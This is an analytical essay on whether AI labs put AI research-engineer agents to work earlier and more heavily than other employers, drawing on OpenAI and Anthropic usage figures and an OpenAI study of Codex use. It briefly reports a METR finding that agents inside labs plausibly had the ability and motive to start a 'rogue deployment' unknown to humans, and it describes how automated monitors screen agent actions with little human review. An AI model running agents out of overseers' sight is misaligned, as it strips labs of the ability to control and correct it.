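# Whether AI labs will use AI research engineers well before the wider economy does

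## What the claim says

The claim is that AI labs use AI agents in their work earlier and more heavily than other employers do, and that autonomous AI research engineers will be a normal part of a lab well before anything comparable is normal in the rest of the economy. An AI lab is a company, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, that trains frontier models, the most capable general AI models of their time. Labs also build agents, which are AI systems that pursue a goal over many steps using tools such as a code editor or a computing cluster. They already use their own agents for AI R&D, the research and engineering that produce new AI models, because much of that work is programming and agents can program.

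People care about this because a lab that adopts agents early may build better agents sooner, and can then use those as well. At a bank, early adoption speeds up work on banking software instead.

Whether the claim is true depends a good deal on what counts as a research engineer, what counts as an agent doing the job, and what "earlier" means.

### A research engineer's week

Piskala (2026), in *The AI Roles Continuum*, used job adverts and descriptions from the big AI companies to work out what their technical staff do. Research engineers implement ideas in code, set up large training runs, maintain the shared codebase and build tools for other researchers. Their work overlaps heavily with that of research scientists, and Anthropic gives all its technical staff the same job title.

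Epoch AI's *Toward an O*NET for AI R&D* (2026) gives a finer breakdown. Epoch AI is a research organisation that tracks AI progress, and O*NET is the database economists use to split about 1,000 American occupations into tasks. O*NET's nearest entry to "AI researcher at a lab" begins with analysing problems to develop solutions involving hardware and software, which could describe many other computing jobs. Epoch AI therefore wrote its own list of over sixty tasks in six phases: decide, design, build, run, analyse and communicate.

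An engineer's team might suspect that a new way of filtering training data would make a model better at mathematics. On Monday the team decides whether to give the idea any computing power. The engineer then designs the test, choosing how big a model to train, what to compare it with and how large a gain would count. To build the test, the engineer writes the filter, produces the dataset and codes the evaluation. Running it takes up the middle of the week, because someone has to watch the training run, notice when it goes wrong and get it back on course. (Epoch AI's "run" phase also covers keeping the hardware healthy and keeping finished models available to users.) On Thursday the engineer analyses the results and tries to work out whether the improvement is real or the comparison model had a bug. On Friday the engineer writes up the results and perhaps argues about whether the filter belongs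 in the next big model.

Researchers interviewed for Epoch AI's *Interviewing AI researchers on automation of AI R&D* (2024) described their work as a loop of hypothesis, experiment and result, in which they form hypotheses quickly and spend most of their time implementing experiments. They also thought engineering was easier to automate than coming up with ideas.

So far that looks right. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) sorted the output of the company's coding agents into Epoch AI's six phases. In January 2026 most of it was research and infrastructure code. By August every category had grown, with notable increases in technical help and monitoring runs, but high-level planning was still a minimal fraction. That fraction may understate the agents' part in planning, because OpenAI counted tokens (the fragments of text that a model produces), and a decision takes far fewer of them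 than a program does. But OpenAI also states that people still set the research priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* gives an example of what an agent can take over in the "run" phase. A routine upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs, and an engineer gave Claude, the company's model, access to the cluster and little else. Claude tested one setting at a time, found the obscure debugging flag responsible, reproduced the crash and confirmed a fix. This took about two hours, and Anthropic says it would normally take two to three days of work.

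An AI research engineer is an agent that writes AI research code, runs and debugs experiments, and analyses results. The definition doesn't require it to choose what to research. OpenAI's "research intern", a goal the company said it had reached by September 2026, fits this definition reasonably well. OpenAI uses the term for a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

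The claim is worth arguing about only if it compares labs' use of agents in their core work with other employers' use of agents in theirs. Taken literally, it is close to trivial, because labs do most frontier AI research and so will be the first to use machines that do it.

### From code completion to a bare goal

"Using AI to write code" can mean very different things. With code completion, the model suggests the next few lines as the programmer types, and the programmer accepts or ignores them. A supervised agent edits files and runs the code itself, while a person reads the changes, answers questions and steps in when it goes wrong. An agent given only a goal has to work out how to reach it.

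Anthropic illustrates the difference with the tasks its employees get as they gain experience. A newcomer is told to fix a broken export button. Someone more experienced has to find out why the network slows down under heavy load. The most senior people decide what the team should build next quarter. As of June 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude could handle underspecified problems like the network one, but still had large gaps in its judgement about which goals to choose.

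Epoch AI has a scale for this, which it applies task by task:

| Level | Name | What the AI does |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Not used | Adds nothing |
| 1 | Marginal | Helps with the odd lookup or bit of polishing; the work itself stays the same |
| 2 | Assists | Speeds up parts of the task; a person drives and reviews everything |
| 3 | Collaborates | Does large chunks under close direction; a person makes the decisions and joins up the pieces |
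| 4 | Leads | Completes most of the task from a high-level request; a person supervises, corrects and approves |
| 5 | Autonomous | Does the whole task with little or no human involvement |

Code completion sits at level 1 or 2, a supervised agent at about level 3, and an agent given only a goal at level 4. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, which covers how Anthropic applies the scale to itself, describes a level 5 system as one that, without human involvement, would spot the problem, decide what work it required, and develop, test and deploy a solution. Anthropic put about a quarter of its AI R&D at level 4 in August 2026 and none at level 5, according to Engadget's *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*.

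The answer largely depends on which level counts. If level 2 is enough, much of the software industry adopted AI years ago, and the labs have little lead over it. If level 5 is required, nobody has adopted it, including the labs. The comparison is more interesting at levels 3 and 4, but the ratings there are still uncertain. Epoch AI calls its own scores quite subjective and warns that a list based on how humans work could entirely miss what matters if AI systems do research differently.

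### Four meanings of "earlier"

*AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025), a report for the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, defines internal deployment as making an AI system available exclusively to the organisation that developed it. That definition suits a report mainly concerned with systems that outsiders never see. It is too narrow for measuring adoption, because it leaves out cases such as an Anthropic engineer who spends all day using a version of Claude that anyone can buy. In the wider sense, internal deployment is the use of an AI system inside the company that built it, whether or not the company also sells it.

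The adoption lead is the time by which, or the degree to which, labs' use of agents is ahead of other employers' use. It could be a lead in any of four things:

1. Access: lab staff can use a model before outsiders can.
2. Spread: a larger share of lab staff use agents.
3. Delegation: each person hands over more work.
4. Supervision: people check less of what the agents do.

Early access to a system and wide use of it within a lab often go together, but they don't have to. Stix and colleagues point out that a company might open a new system to everyone on its staff, to selected teams, or only to a few people such as its leadership. In the leadership-only case, the lab has access before the rest of the world, but almost nobody on its staff uses the system.

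Spread and delegation can diverge just as easily. In August 2026, an OpenAI researcher at the 90th percentile of agent use consumed roughly ten times as much AI computing, by price, as the median researcher, but a headcount of agent users would count each of them once. State of AI's *No, 80% of Anthropic's Engineers Haven't Moved to Agents* (2026) rebutted a widely shared post that confused spread with delegation by claiming that 80% of Anthropic's engineers had switched to agents. The figure was actually the share of merged code that Claude had written. Heavy use by a minority of engineers could produce a share like that, as could moderate use by all of them.

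Researchers can also delegate more work to agents without supervising it less. OpenAI looked at tasks that its agents completed successfully and that would take a person four to eight hours. In over half of them, a human had intervened at least once.

Supervision can also change without a new model. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* looked at Claude Code, the company's publicly sold coding agent. In the longest-running sessions, the time the agent worked before stopping rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 in three months. The rise was smooth across model releases, which Anthropic takes as a sign that models could already handle more autonomy than people gave them. If so, a customer could overtake a lab on this measure just by supervising its agents less.

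Low supervision is an odd measure of who is ahead, because a careless two-person company that approves everything automatically will rank above any lab. Mint reports that at Anthropic an automated monitor screens every agent action before it takes effect, so less human checking does not necessarily mean less checking overall. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* treats the share of research that AI performs and the oversight of agents as two separate measurements, which seems right.

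### Three hard cases

A start-up of ten engineers might run agents all day on a model that anyone can rent. This is plausible, since Anthropic found that Claude Code's users, most of them outside the labs, spend an average of 20 hours a week with it. The start-up trains no frontier models, so it is not an AI lab and its use of agents is not internal deployment. It trails the labs on access but could match or beat them on spread, delegation and supervision. If it did, it would refute the version of the claim in which only labs can work this way. It would barely weaken the version about the wider economy, because one keen start-up is almost no evidence about the average employer. The labs' lead will be much smaller when they are compared with the keenest outsiders than when they are compared with everyone else.

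Large technology companies that train frontier models and also sell ordinary software are harder to classify. Google reportedly generated more than a quarter of its new code with AI in 2024. Presumably most of that code was for products rather than AI research, but the figure doesn't separate the two. Meta used an early internal system, TestGen-LLM, on Instagram and Facebook, which is internal deployment but has nothing to do with building better models. Job titles don't help either, since Piskala quotes a new "research scientist" at Meta whose job was mainly to write back-end software. It makes sense to count the teams that build models as the lab and the rest of the company as a software firm with unusually good access to AI, but public data rarely allow this. OpenAI's figures do single out its research organisation, but the company calls everyone in it a "researcher", including people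 who manage projects.

Suppose a lab's lawyers use a coding agent to sort through contracts. This is internal deployment, and it raises the share of the lab's staff who use agents, but the agent is not an AI research engineer, and no model gets better because of it. Company-wide adoption figures include this kind of use, so they can overstate agents' share of the research. The lawyers' use is still evidence about why labs adopt agents early. If they use agents far more than lawyers elsewhere do, the cause must be something about working at a lab, not the model being especially good at machine learning code.

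### Strong and weak forms

Stix and colleagues stated the strong form of the claim in April 2025, writing that the world's most advanced future systems "will first be deployed inside the frontier AI companies developing them". Part of this is hard to dispute, because a company has to build a system before anyone else can use it. But they also predict that labs will use a growing number of their systems only in-house, possibly for the systems' whole working lives, and will apply them mainly to AI R&D. This prediction could easily turn out false, as it would if a lab released each model as soon as it was ready.

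Stix and colleagues admit that the public evidence in 2025 was thin, consisting of a handful of cases such as the six months OpenAI had GPT-4 before releasing it. Outsiders still see mostly what the companies choose to publish. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, describes the available information on automated AI R&D as almost fully dependent on patchy, voluntary releases.

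In the weaker form of the claim, labs lead by months, software firms follow soon after, and most other employers come later. Labs wouldn't need secret models for this, because they could adopt publicly available tools sooner and use them more heavily. One could test this form by comparing how widely labs and good software companies use the tools and how much work they delegate to them, and it would be wrong if the two looked alike.

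There are four reasons to expect some lead, and they predict different patterns. The first is that models may master research engineering before other work. If so, software firms, whose work is similar, should adopt AI almost as early as the labs, and people who aren't programmers should adopt it much later. The second is that labs can adopt AI more easily, because their work is already digital and their staff know what the models can do. If so, the labs' lawyers should also adopt AI earlier than other lawyers.

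The third reason is incentive. Stix and colleagues describe AI researchers as the scarcest and most valuable labour a lab has, so a company that can multiply that labour has reason to spend enormous sums on running agents. That kind of lead would show up more in how much work each person delegates than in headcount. The last reason is access to models before their release. A lead that came only from access should shrink on the day the model goes on sale, but it may not vanish. After OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, the newsletter The Rundown AI suggested that public access might not immediately offset the experience that researchers inside the lab had already built up.

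The strong form depends mainly on labs having access to models that others don't, and labs have an incentive to keep those models in-house. The weak form could be true even if every lab released every model the day it was finished.

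## How much AI labs use agents in their own research

In August 2026 the median researcher at OpenAI used more than $600 worth of AI computing a day through coding agents, and Anthropic had about 30,000 agents running at any one time on its main internal platform. Both companies published these figures in September. Agents are almost certainly now part of ordinary research work at both labs. How much extra research the labs get from them is much less clear, because spending on agents, agent hours and lines of code can all rise without any increase in research.

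### What OpenAI's researchers spend

At the start of 2026, the median researcher at OpenAI made only modest use of coding agents. OpenAI reported in a post on 6 September that by mid-August the median researcher was using more than $600 worth of tokens a day, and the researcher at the 90th percentile more than $7,000. These amounts are at API prices, which are what an outside developer would pay. Over 250 working days they would come to $150,000 and $1.75 million per person, though the tokens presumably cost OpenAI less than that to produce.

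The median is the best number in the post for judging how widely the research staff use agents, because a few heavy users can raise the total or the average but not the median. A median of $600 a day means that about half of OpenAI's research organisation, including project managers and infrastructure staff, must have been using at least that much.

OpenAI also reported that agent use was growing faster among its researchers than in its other teams. But the programmer and blogger Simon Willison (2026) wrote that OpenAI, "like pretty much everyone else", saw agents take off in 2026.

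A token bill is the amount of text the agents read and wrote, multiplied by a price. An agent that rereads a large codebase for every question costs more than one that keeps notes, and may get no more done. A researcher who gives the same bug to five agents and keeps the best fix pays roughly five times as much for one fix. Moving to a more expensive model also raises the bill, whether or not the researcher needed a better model. Price cuts cause the opposite error. If OpenAI halved its prices, the median would drop to about $300 without anybody working differently.

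### Three agent-workdays for every human one

Until June 2026, OpenAI's researchers worked more hours than their agents did. By mid-August, the research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday, even though the company had by then restricted research on its newest model. Jungco (2026), in *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here*, notes that this may sound like three extra researchers for each human one.

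An agent-workday is eight hours of running time, so 3.1 agent-workdays per researcher each day is about 25 hours. One agent running day and night, or three running through office hours, would supply nearly all of that. Because the figure measures only how long agents ran, an agent stuck on a missing file all night adds as much to the total as one that spends the same hours finishing an experiment.

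In April 2026 Anthropic published an experiment that compared Claude agents with human researchers on an open problem in AI safety, roughly whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The score was how much they closed the gap between the weak supervisor's own performance and the strong model's performance after training on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in around a week. The agents closed 97%, using 800 hours of combined running time and roughly $18,000 of computing power.

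Those 800 hours are 100 agent-workdays, compared with perhaps ten human workdays. The agents got about four times as far with ten times the labour, so on this task each agent-workday achieved less than half as much as a researcher's day. That comparison is crude, since the last part of the gap was probably the hardest. Anthropic also cautions that the result didn't transfer cleanly to production-scale models, and that people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rubric. Still, the agents got much further overall, and a lab with spare computing power may not care that they achieved less per hour.

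Agent hours can fall when models improve. If OpenAI made its model twice as fast and changed nothing else, the same work would take half as long and the figure of 3.1 would fall to about 1.5. A slower model that spends longer on reasoning before each step would raise it.

OpenAI also tracks how many researchers run four or more agents at once, and that number is rising. The count includes subagents, which an agent starts to split up a job, so a researcher who types one instruction could be counted as running four agents.

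### What the agents do at OpenAI

Agents' technical help grew notably at OpenAI during 2026, and it has changed how people seek help. Several teams had held office hours where researchers could bring a broken experiment. Attendance fell during 2026, and one team has stopped holding the sessions. Posts to one of the main internal technical support channels also fell, and OpenAI knows of no other human-run channel where those questions went instead.

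Researchers with a problem could ask a colleague or an agent, and more of them chose the agent. This evidence is partly anecdotal, but it is more convincing than the token figures because nobody can inflate it by leaving an agent running overnight. An Anthropic employee described the same change with some regret, saying that Claude is faster but "each of these is a lost bid for human collaboration".

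In August 2026, OpenAI's researchers also ran more experiments per active experimenter than at any time since the company began tracking this in January 2025. This is the closest thing in the post to a measure of research, but OpenAI's computing power also grew a lot over the period, which would have led to more experiments with or without agents. The count can also rise if researchers split one large experiment into ten small ones, or if experiments become so easy to launch that they choose them less carefully.

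To find out whether the agents succeed, OpenAI had another AI system review the sessions, estimate how long each task would take a person, and judge the outcome. Success rates generally rose between January and July across several levels of difficulty. OpenAI excluded sessions with uncertain outcomes, which is reasonable but probably tilts the sample towards engineering, where it is easy to check whether code runs, and away from the parts of research where success is harder to judge.

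People intervened in over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks. This figure gives equal weight to a one-sentence clarification and a complete change of approach.

OpenAI nevertheless considers that it has met its autumn 2025 goal of having an automated research intern by September 2026. Fortune (2026) noted that the company judged this by its own metrics. The need for intervention doesn't contradict the claim, because what OpenAI means by an intern works under human direction. The claim is less well supported for longer tasks. Some of the intern's tasks are supposed to be ones that would take a skilled person a few days, but the intervention figure OpenAI highlights covers tasks of at most eight hours, and the company says human steering matters more as tasks become more complex. Its next goal, an automated AI researcher by March 2028, is much more ambitious.

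### Who writes Anthropic's code

In August 2025, Anthropic surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers, held 53 long interviews and studied internal usage data from Claude Code. Anthropic (2025) described its employees as some of the earliest adopters of AI and concluded that AI was radically changing software developers' work. The company's best-known figures since then have come from its code and work records.

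Anthropic reported in its June essay *When AI builds itself* that, as of May 2026, Claude had written more than 80% of the code the company was accepting into its shared codebase. The share was in the low single digits before Claude Code launched as a research preview in February 2025.

Anthropic's leaders have publicly estimated 90% or more, but that includes scripts and experimental code. The company considers its 80% figure conservative because its attribution system misses some of Claude's work, and the lines not attributed to Claude include files generated by other software.

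The firmer of the two numbers covers only merged code, which is less relevant to AI research than scripts and experimental code. An engineer who tests a new way of filtering training data may throw the test code away a week later without ever merging it, so the number excludes it. The number does include product code, such as a new button in the Claude app.

An AI's share of the code is also a poor guide to how much work gets done. If an engineer writes 100 lines a day and Claude writes 400, Claude's share is 80%. If the engineer then stops writing code and Claude continues at the same rate, its share rises to 100%, but the total falls from 500 lines a day to 400.

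Anthropic's other code figure avoids that problem, because it counts the total. Lines merged per engineer per day stayed flat from 2021 to 2024 and began to climb in 2025, when Claude started running code itself and engineers no longer had to copy its suggestions across. The climb steepened in 2026. In the second quarter of that year the typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. (The essay's opening gives the comparison period as 2021 to 2025, which can't be quite right if the increase had already started by then. The detailed account uses 2024.)

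Anthropic itself says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. A model can write 200 lines where a good programmer would write 50. Many staff also thought that Claude's code was worse than human code in late 2025 and only about as good by mid-2026, so some of the early growth was in worse code. Anthropic doesn't reward people for writing more lines, which removes one obvious reason to pad them. But code has become easier to produce everywhere. GitHub, where most of the world's programmers keep their code, recorded about one billion commits (saved batches of changes) in 2025 and was on course for about 14 billion in 2026, though software has presumably not become 14 times better.

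Some of the additional code is work that nobody would otherwise have done. In April 2026 Claude shipped over 800 fixes that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that the same work would have taken a person four years. The fixes were useful, but they didn't save Anthropic four years of work, because the company wouldn't have put that much time into them.

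Kwa (2026), a researcher at the evaluation organisation METR, has separately tried to estimate how much more research an eightfold increase in code might produce. In August, Anthropic believed that AI had made its research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026).

Anthropic also reports that Claude Code succeeded in 76% of sessions on the most open-ended tasks in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. This rate can't be compared directly with OpenAI's figure on interventions to tell whose agents need less help. Anthropic counts a session as a success only if the agent needed no corrections, while OpenAI's figure is the share of successes in which a human stepped in. The tasks also differ, and at both companies an AI system did the judging.

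Anthropic also uses Claude as an automated reviewer that checks each proposed code change for bugs and security flaws before it can merge. When Anthropic ran the reviewer over old changes, it found that the reviewer would have caught roughly a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai, its chatbot site. That is a good result for an additional check on the work of strong engineers, but it would be poor if the reviewer were the only check.

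### How Claude came to "lead" 26% of the work

In September 2026 Anthropic tried to measure AI's part in the research itself with its Anthropic R&D Automation Index, which applies Epoch AI's scale to the company's own work. The index put 26% of AI R&D in August at level 4, where Claude "leads" and a person supervises, and none at level 5, where no human would be involved.

IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes how the company built the index:

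1. Anthropic took a sample of its internal work records from July 2026, including Slack messages and other documents, and drew from it about 15,000 tasks involved in developing models.
2. It sorted the tasks into a tree with 542 entries at various levels of detail. Of these, 378 were at the finest level.
3. Claude investigated how people at Anthropic carry out each kind of task and how much AI does.
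4. Separate instances of Claude, acting as judges, read the findings and assigned the automation levels.

More than 90% of the work was rated level 3 or above. Reuters' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* describes AI as having "collaborated with humans" on this share of the research. The share includes the 26% that Claude led, so about two thirds of the work was at level 3, one step short of leading.

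In the index, the share that Claude led grew at least 25-fold in about half a year. Mint puts it at under 1% in February, and Reuters puts it at 1% in March.

Claude's abilities may have grown much more slowly than that, because the levels have sharp cutoffs. If Claude did nearly all of a task in February but an engineer still had to join the pieces together at the end, the task would be at level 3. If a new model could join them itself by August, the task would move to level 4. If a quarter of the tasks were close to that cutoff, a modest improvement would move them all to level 4 within months. Claude could also become far more useful at level 3 tasks without changing the 26%.

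The share can also rise without more research getting done. An automation level describes who does the work, but is weak evidence of how well they do it or whether it was worth doing. If a tired researcher stops giving detailed directions, the task moves towards level 4, but the results may be worse. Small jobs also take so little effort with agents that a lab may take on thousands of minor clean-up tasks that Claude can lead. If each counts as a piece of work, Claude's share goes up even though people are doing exactly the same research as before.

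The index may also be unreliable because Claude both studied the work and graded its own part in it. Using separate Claude instances as judges helps, because a judge has less reason to defend the first instance's conclusions, but if Claude models tend to overrate what Claude can do, the judges probably do too. The Slack records could instead make the index too low, because people write about work that is difficult or going wrong and may not mention a job that an agent finished overnight without problems.

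Another Anthropic test shows one way to check for this kind of bias. A Claude judge looked at moments when a researcher had gone off course and compared the researcher's decision with what various Claude models would have done next. It preferred the best model's suggestions 64% of the time. When Anthropic repeated the test at 127 moments when the researcher had chosen well, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time, which a judge that simply favoured Claude wouldn't have done. A similar check for the automation index would have people who know the work grade a sample of the tasks to see whether they agree.

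The index is the best attempt so far, because it covers the whole range of research work and distinguishes between agents helping with that work and leading it. A change from 26% to 60% over the next year would be meaningful if Anthropic kept the task list and the judges the same, but the exact value of 26% is much less reliable.

### Thirty thousand agents

Ghaffary, in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, wrote that over 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at Anthropic at any one time in August. According to Mint's more exact account, the count was about 30,000 and covered only the company's most-used internal platform, so agents running elsewhere in the company would add to it.

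Thirty thousand agents running around the clock would be 90,000 agent-workdays a day. To match OpenAI's ratio of 3.1, Anthropic would need about 29,000 researchers, which is surely far more than it has. Perhaps Anthropic runs many more agents per person, but it seems at least as likely that the two companies count differently. For instance, they may differ on whether an agent counts as running while it waits for something to finish.

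Anthropic's agents may spend much of their time waiting. Its monitoring system analysed more than a billion agent decisions in August, which is about one per agent every 80 seconds if spread over 30,000 agents for the month. A busy coding agent can act much faster than that. This is a loose estimate, because it depends on what Anthropic calls a decision and on whether the two figures cover the same agents. The number of agents is easy to misread in any case, because if one agent splits its job among ten others, the count rises by ten while the lab still has one job under way.

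The company's human reviewers see very little of this activity, according to the same monitoring data. The monitor that screens every action blocked about one in 47,000, or a little over 20,000 in the month. A second system checks finished work and flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, of which about 50 reach a person. Engineers also supervise their own agents, but people can read only a small fraction of what 30,000 agents produce.

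Anthropic says that in a sample week in July, safety research used about 6% of its computing power for AI R&D, but about 12% of the computing power used for research that AI carried out. This suggests that its agents focus somewhat more on safety than its research as a whole does. Reuters reports that the company regards both figures as conservative, because it counted work as capability research if it helped safety and capability equally. According to IT之家, Anthropic also says that safety research usually needs less computing power than training frontier models, so shares of computing power understate the effort that goes into it.

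### What outsiders have seen, and the other labs

Nearly everything above comes from the two companies. The closest thing to an outside check is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), for which Anthropic gave METR access to internal information. METR could publish its main conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could speed up other AI developers. METR also reports that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations and that researchers at both organisations were quite unsure how to read it, so even people with the internal data couldn't easily tell how much research the agents were doing.

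Anthropic says it will place evaluators from several independent organisations inside the company to monitor measures like the automation index. If these evaluators could regrade a sample of the tasks, that would address the most serious weakness of the 26% figure.

Much less is known about how other labs use agents. METR's *Progress Report* (2026), covering March to June, describes a study in which METR had access to the most capable internal models at Google and Meta, as well as at Anthropic and OpenAI, and to nonpublic information about how the companies used them. METR concluded that agents inside AI companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without any human knowing. This suggests that agents already do real work, with real access to company systems, beyond the two labs that have published detailed figures. The study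 doesn't show how much of the research they do.

AI reportedly wrote more than a quarter of Google's new code in 2024, but that figure doesn't show how many agents a Google DeepMind researcher runs or how often that researcher has to step in. It is two years old, covers the whole company, and dates from before agents could take on long tasks. Meta's use of an AI tool to write tests for Instagram is even weaker evidence about its AI research. The adoption lead is therefore best documented at OpenAI and Anthropic, which may well be unusual. Both sell coding agents, so they have a commercial reason to use them heavily and to publicize that use.

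## How use in labs compares with use elsewhere

Most of the figures on heavy agent use at OpenAI and Anthropic have no outside equivalent, so they don't show whether the labs use agents more than other employers do. The best exception is *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026), which measured how OpenAI's staff, outside organisations and private individuals used Codex, OpenAI's agent for coding and other office work. It found OpenAI far ahead of both other groups. In June 2026, outside organisations reached a share of users that OpenAI had passed at least ten months earlier.

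All six authors were OpenAI employees or paid contractors, and OpenAI sells Codex. But only OpenAI has the usage records, and measuring one product the same way for everyone avoids many of the problems of comparing a lab's figures with a survey.

### One product, three groups of users

The study covers people who had used either ChatGPT or Codex in the previous 28 days. "Organisational" users are on the Business and Enterprise plans, and "individual" users are on personal plans, including the free one. For each group, the researchers measured how many people had used Codex and what share of their output tokens came from Codex rather than ChatGPT. They also looked at whether Codex users ran several agents at once and whether they used "skills", saved instructions for a recurring job such as preparing a team's weekly report.

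The figures below are for June 2026. The first-row figure for OpenAI's staff comes from The Next Web's *OpenAI says nearly all its employees have switched from chatbots to Codex*, and the rest come from the paper.

| Measure | OpenAI staff | Organisational users | Individual users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used Codex in the past 28 days | nearly 98% | 17.3% | under 1% |
| Codex's share of the group's output tokens | 99.8% | 63.3% | 16.5% |
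| Codex users who ran agents in parallel that week | 89.3% | 32.6% | 36.1% |
| Codex users who used a skill that week | 96.2% | 30.4% | 25.7% |

The relevant comparison is between OpenAI and the organisations. The individual figures are the least useful here because they include anyone who asks ChatGPT for a recipe.

The last two rows cover only people who use Codex. Outside OpenAI, these are the keenest sixth of organisational users, while at OpenAI they are almost the entire staff, including people who would never have tried an agent elsewhere. Two thirds of the outside users never had two agents working at the same time, while 28.6% of OpenAI's users had five or more working at once at some point in the week. The gap is more striking because one would expect the keener group to use the tool in more advanced ways.

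On 11 June, the median OpenAI employee's agents worked for 2.5 hours. At the 99th percentile, the figure was about 71 hours a day, or roughly three agents running around the clock.

### How many months behind

One way to measure the gap is to find when OpenAI's staff were at the level of use that outside organisations reached in June 2026.

For the share of people using Codex at all, that level is 17.3%. The Next Web reports that OpenAI's share was roughly 40% in August 2025. The paper's main text doesn't state that number, so it presumably comes from a chart. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* (2026) reports that the average worker there produced less than 10% of their tokens on Codex through August 2025. Both figures can be true if many people had tried Codex but few relied on it.

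If OpenAI was already at 40% in August 2025, it passed 17.3% before then, and outside organisations lag it by at least ten months. The lag can't be much more than fourteen months unless OpenAI's staff were using Codex heavily before it launched in April 2025. At outside organisations, the share in August 2025 was just above zero, according to Axios' *AI agents are here for real this time*.

Other measures give shorter lags:

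| Measure | Outside organisations, June 2026 | When OpenAI passed that level | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who used Codex in the past 28 days | 17.3% | Before August 2025 | At least 10 months |
| Codex's share of the average engineer's tokens | 26.8% | By December 2025 | About 6 months or more |
| Codex's share of the average legal worker's tokens | 1.9% | Early 2026 | Roughly 2 to 5 months |

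The engineers' figure is a minimum because OpenAI's engineers had already passed half by December 2025. Johnston and colleagues say that outside organisations in June looked much like OpenAI did in the second half of 2025, which would put the lag between six months and a year.

The lawyers' short lag is the most misleading of the three. Legal and recruiting staff at OpenAI barely used Codex in January 2026, but it accounted for about 20% of their tokens by early April and about 75% within another month. Outside lawyers were at 2% in June, roughly where OpenAI's lawyers had been only a few months earlier. To stay five months behind, they would have had to reach 75% by about October, which seems very unlikely. A lag in months measures how long ago the leader was at the follower's current level, so it can be small just because the leader's use only recently began to rise.

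### Comparing engineers with engineers

Some of the gap between OpenAI and other companies must come from the mix of jobs, because OpenAI employs many more engineers than an ordinary company and engineers took up agents first almost everywhere. But the mix of jobs can't explain most of the gap, because the average lawyer or recruiter at OpenAI produced more than 85% of their tokens on Codex, compared with 26.8% for the average engineer at an outside organisation.

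Suppose that every organisational user was an engineer, and that they all behaved as the engineers there do now. Their average would be 26.8%. The average across OpenAI's whole staff, including its lawyers, was above 85%. So this absurdly generous adjustment still leaves a gap of nearly 60 points. (The figures for outside engineers come from firms with good records of job titles, which may differ a bit from the rest.)

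On average, Codex accounts for 99% of a software engineer's tokens at OpenAI and 26.8% outside it. But its share of all the outside engineers' tokens combined is 88.3%. Both outside figures can be right if a minority of those engineers use Codex very heavily. For example, if seven of ten engineers used only ChatGPT and three used only Codex, the average Codex share would be 30%. For Codex to account for 88% of the total, each of the three would have to generate about 17 times as many tokens as each of the seven.

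The low averages outside OpenAI probably reflect mostly how few people use Codex at all, as Johnston and colleagues say. At least 27% of the outside engineers must have used it, because nobody can produce more than 100% of their tokens in Codex. Some of those people may well work much as OpenAI's engineers do, but most of OpenAI's customers, unlike OpenAI, don't have a whole workforce that works that way.

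"Engineer" also covers many different jobs. Research engineers at other companies would be the nearest outside equivalent of a lab's research staff, but they made up only about 0.5% of organisational Codex users. The largest group, at 18%, was full-stack engineers, who build both the visible and the hidden parts of an application. Those jobs have a lot in common with engineering at a lab, but the two are not fully comparable.

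### What distorts the comparison

The biggest problem is that the study has no data on the use of other companies' products. An outside engineer who programs entirely with Claude Code and occasionally asks ChatGPT a question counts as someone who doesn't use agents. OpenAI's staff presumably do very little work with rival agents, so the study underestimates agent use mainly outside OpenAI.

The error could be large. Huxiu's *被骂了一年的Codex，怎么突然爆了？* (2026), a Chinese account of Codex's growth, says that Codex had under a million weekly users in the first quarter of 2026, less than 25% of Claude Code's number. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called the first half of the year difficult and said that OpenAI had little presence in the conversation about coding tools, according to Exame's *Após semestre difícil, OpenAI vê receita anualizada crescer 70%, diz Brockman* (2026).

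If half of the outside engineers' remaining work with AI went through Claude Code or a similar tool, their true agent share in June would have been about 63% instead of 27%. OpenAI's engineers reached that level around the turn of the year, so the outside engineers would lag by about five or six months, and the gap would be 36 points instead of 72. The figure of half is made up, but not unreasonable. A similar correction would change the lawyers' figures much less, because they are less likely to use a rival coding agent.

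Even if 17.3% is too low for engineers at OpenAI's customers, it is probably too high for employers in general. Every organisational user in the study works somewhere that pays for one of OpenAI's business plans, so the study leaves out employers without one.

Price is another difference between OpenAI and its customers. OpenAI does not limit how much AI its employees use, and the paper describes their use as cheap at the margin. Customers have to pay, and matching the median OpenAI researcher's $600 a day would be expensive. An OpenAI employee can try an agent on a task it will probably fail, or run three agents where one would do, without justifying the cost.

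OpenAI also pushed its staff to use Codex. The Next Web criticised the paper for not addressing whether the company encourages this, which is a little unfair, since the paper mentions training sessions and an internal effort to get Codex into more of the company's work. But the paper doesn't try to separate how much of the use came from that effort and how much came from Codex being useful. Other labs may have the same problem. Meta, for example, introduced a leaderboard in April that ranked teams by the tokens they consumed.

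OpenAI's employees did use agents more than people elsewhere, but they had free tokens and training. Some of that lead would probably disappear if OpenAI charged its own departments the full price.

### The heaviest users outside the labs

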